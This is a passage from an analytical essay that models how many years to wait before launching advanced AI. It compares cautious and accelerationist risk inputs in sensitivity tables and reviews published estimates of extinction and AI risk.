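The cautious person and the accelerationist are both longtermists and use the same formula. The first year of waiting raises the expected value by 1.8 percentage points for the cautious person but lowers it by about half a point for the accelerationist, for whom the loss from waiting is roughly 20 times the gain in safety.

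Someone who gives each profile an even chance of being right does best by waiting about 13 years. The average expected value is then 0.925, compared with 0.888 for launching now and 0.903 for waiting 30 years. Launching now is best only for someone at least 81 percent confident in the accelerationist's inputs.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the cautious profile and replaces one input at a time with the accelerationist's.

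| Change to the cautious profile | Best wait | Value of launching now | Value at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| $p_0$ falls to 5% | 16 years | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| $b$ rises to 0.3% | 19 years | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| $g$ falls to −0.2% | 19 years | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| $v$ rises to 0.5 | 23 years | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| $k$ falls to 1% | 79 years | 0.80 | 0.84 |

No single swap makes it best to launch immediately. Slower safety progress lengthens the best wait, because the risk takes longer to reach an acceptable level. But waiting also becomes much less valuable, since a 79-year delay gains only 4 percentage points instead of 16. If $k$ falls further, to 0.5 percent, the best wait drops to 36 years, and below 0.4 percent it is best to launch immediately.

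Swapping two inputs can reverse the answer, but only if one of them is $k$. A $k$ of 1 percent means launching now when combined with the accelerationist's $p_0$, $b$ or $g$, but still leaves a wait of nearly 10 years when combined with the accelerationist's $v$. If $k$ stays at 10 percent, swapping any two of the other inputs leaves a wait of at least 5 years.

The accelerationist's answer is harder to change. No single cautious input reverses it, and it takes both a $k$ of 10 percent and a $p_0$ of 20 percent to produce a wait of 7 years. The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others held fixed, to reverse each person's advice.

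| Input | The cautious person launches now if it is | The accelerationist waits if it is |
|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | Below 1% | Above 67% |
| $k$ | Below 0.4% | Above 19.5% |
| $b$ | Above 2.5% | No possible value |
| $g$ | Below −2.4% | Above +0.27% |
| $v$ | Above 0.95 | Below −5.7 |

Arguing about $v$ alone is therefore unlikely to settle a disagreement between these two. To change sides, the accelerationist would have to think an AI-run future is more than five times as bad as a human-led one is good.

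### Published estimates of the risk

Background risk is the only input with a long historical record, and that record covers only natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years to set an upper limit on this natural risk. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000. The record might be misleading because only a species that survived can look back on it, but in their simplest model, correcting for this changes the strictest limit by only about 20 percent.

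The cautious profile's $b$ of 0.1 percent is 14 times the 1 in 14,000 limit, so nearly all of it must come from human-made dangers such as engineered pathogens. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee exists for these dangers, because our ancestors did not face them. Estimates of human-made risk rest only on people's judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected some of that judgement in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It paid 169 people to make forecasts and argue about them in teams. They included 80 superforecasters, who have good records on shorter-range questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares their forecasts with those in Ord's 2020 book. The table adds a 2023 survey of AI researchers and the expert forecasts in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, collected in May and June 2026. The AI figures are medians,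 except for Ord's and the one marked as a mean. The last column was calculated by rough subtraction.

| Who | Event | By | Risk from AI | Risk from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.6% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (mean 16.2%) | – |
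| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% | – |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% | 5% |

Ord's figures imply a background risk of about 0.08 percent a year, close to the cautious profile's. The accelerationist's 0.3 percent is nearly four times as high. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord 2024) finds that climate risk has since fallen and the risk of nuclear war has risen. But Ord's earlier book put existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1 percent over a century, so tripling it would add just 0.002 percentage points a year to $b$.

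The superforecasters' figures imply a far lower background risk, about 0.008 percent a year. Even that may be too high, because their separate forecasts for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only about 0.09 percent by 2100. The institute asked about total risk separately, and it isn't clear what makes up the rest of the 0.6 percent.

In this model, the superforecasters' figures can support waiting, even though people sometimes cite them as a reason not to worry about AI. In a survey after the tournament, those who responded put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AGI arrives by 2070. With that as $p_0$, a $b$ of 0.008 percent and a $k$ of 10 percent, the best wait is 25 years. With a $k$ of 1 percent, it is still 23 years. The superforecasters think AI is fairly safe but the rest of the world is even safer, so waiting adds very little risk.

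Nobody knows how accurate these forecasts are. The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, which would be a reason to trust the low figures if that skill carries over to events decades away. Hadshar notes that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it does. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The length of the wait can depend heavily on which average is taken from the survey of researchers. The accelerationist's 5 percent is the median answer, and the cautious person's 20 percent is a little above the mean. The cautious profile gives a wait of 16 years with the median and 28 years with the mean. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

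Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was 10 percent. This shouldn't count as another expert survey, because Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Experts, polls or forecasts came up in 18 percent of their explanations.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of about 50 percent beforehand. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes estimates from prominent individuals ranging from around 10 percent to 99.9 percent, but many of these people give no date, and they mean different things by "doom".

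$p_0$ is the risk of launching today, so even a perfect forecast of this kind would not measure it. A researcher who says 5 percent is already allowing for the safety work that will happen before the launch. If that researcher expects ten more years of work at a $k$ of 10 percent, the risk of launching today would be about 14 percent. The forecast may also be low because the researcher doubts that anyone will build superintelligence, and that doubt does not affect how dangerous a launch would be.

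### The inputs nobody has measured

None of these estimates covers $k$, the input that matters most in choosing between the two profiles. The 2026 forecasts come closest. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, which suggests that $k$ is positive. But we can't calculate $k$ from the gap between 2 and 10 percent. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, so much of the gap may reflect weaker AI rather than better preparation.

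Nobody has measured $g$ either. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The median expert expected about two, as now, but gave a roughly 25 percent chance of at least four if AI progress is rapid. This is weak evidence against the accelerationist's negative $g$, since it suggests that rapid progress is bad for political freedom. It doesn't help predict who would be in charge after a long pause.

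The difficulty with $v$ is partly philosophical. Experiments might show what an AI system wants, but they can't settle how valuable it would be for the system to get it.

### How the calculation can mislead

Changing one input at a time treats the inputs as independent, but they aren't. People who think AI alignment is very hard tend to choose both a high $p_0$ and a low $k$. With $p_0$ at 50 percent, $k$ at 1 percent and the other cautious inputs unchanged, the best wait is 170 years. Rushing can also change the inputs. If it raised the accelerationist's launch risk from 5 to 10 percent, it would have to bring the launch forward by more than five years to be worthwhile.

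Background risk depends on the other inputs too. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people who expect a more valuable future spend more on safety today, so anything that improves the expected future lowers $b$. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make bioweapons. Background risk might then jump when a pause was due to begin. If it tripled, the cautious person's wait would shrink from 30 years to 19.

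Another weakness is that the calculation assumes safety progress follows a smooth curve. Suppose the cautious person is right about $k$ for five years, and then researchers run out of ideas. The best time to launch is year 5, with an expected value of 0.87, compared with 0.85 for launching in year 30 as planned. But launching in year 5 requires noticing that progress has stopped for good, which may look just like a bad year.

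Leaving out rivals matters more. Let $h$ be the yearly chance that a careless rival launches first, at a fixed risk $r$. With $g$ and $v$ at zero, the cautious person should launch once $p$ falls below

$$\frac{b+hr}{b+h+k}.$$

If $h$ is 5 percent and $r$ is 40 percent, the threshold rises from 1 to 14 percent, and the best wait falls from 30 years to less than 4. If $h$ is 10 percent, it is best to launch now. So a fairly modest threat from a rival can make it best to launch now, which no single swap between the two profiles could do. The threat is also a reason to try to lower $h$, for example through a treaty, before accepting a launch at a risk of 20 percent.

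The 30-year wait may not be available. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much political will they need. Strong international cooperation might allow about 10 years for safety work, US government action might allow 1 to 3 years, and a leading company's own head start might allow 2 to 9 months. With the cautious inputs, waiting 10 years would gain 12 of the 16 percentage points that the full wait would, waiting 2 years would gain 3.5, and waiting 6 months would gain about 1.

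The model also fixes the launch date in advance, so it leaves out anything people might learn while waiting. Suppose the cautious person's 20 percent is the average of two equally likely risks, 1 percent and 39 percent. The best fixed date is still 30 years away. But if a perfect test could show at the outset which risk is real, the best choice would be to launch almost at once if the risk is 1 percent and to wait 37 years if it is 39 percent. The expected value would rise from 0.961 to 0.972.

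Uncertainty about $k$ changes even the fixed date. If $k$ is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but the best wait is only about 15 years. If $k$ is 20 percent, research has by then removed nearly all the risk it ever will, and if $k$ is zero, waiting longer doesn't help.

Learning has its own danger, since people who recalculate every year can always find a reason to wait another. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that could choose the date freely.

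Finally, a result like "30 years" looks far more exact than its inputs. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk from AI at 10 to 20 percent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him saying that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess". If the cautious person's $p_0$, $k$ and $b$ could each be three times higher or lower, the best wait could be anything from zero to 123 years. In seven of the eight combinations of extremes, the best wait is at least six years. The exception combines a low launch risk and slow safety progress with a high background risk, much like the accelerationist's profile.
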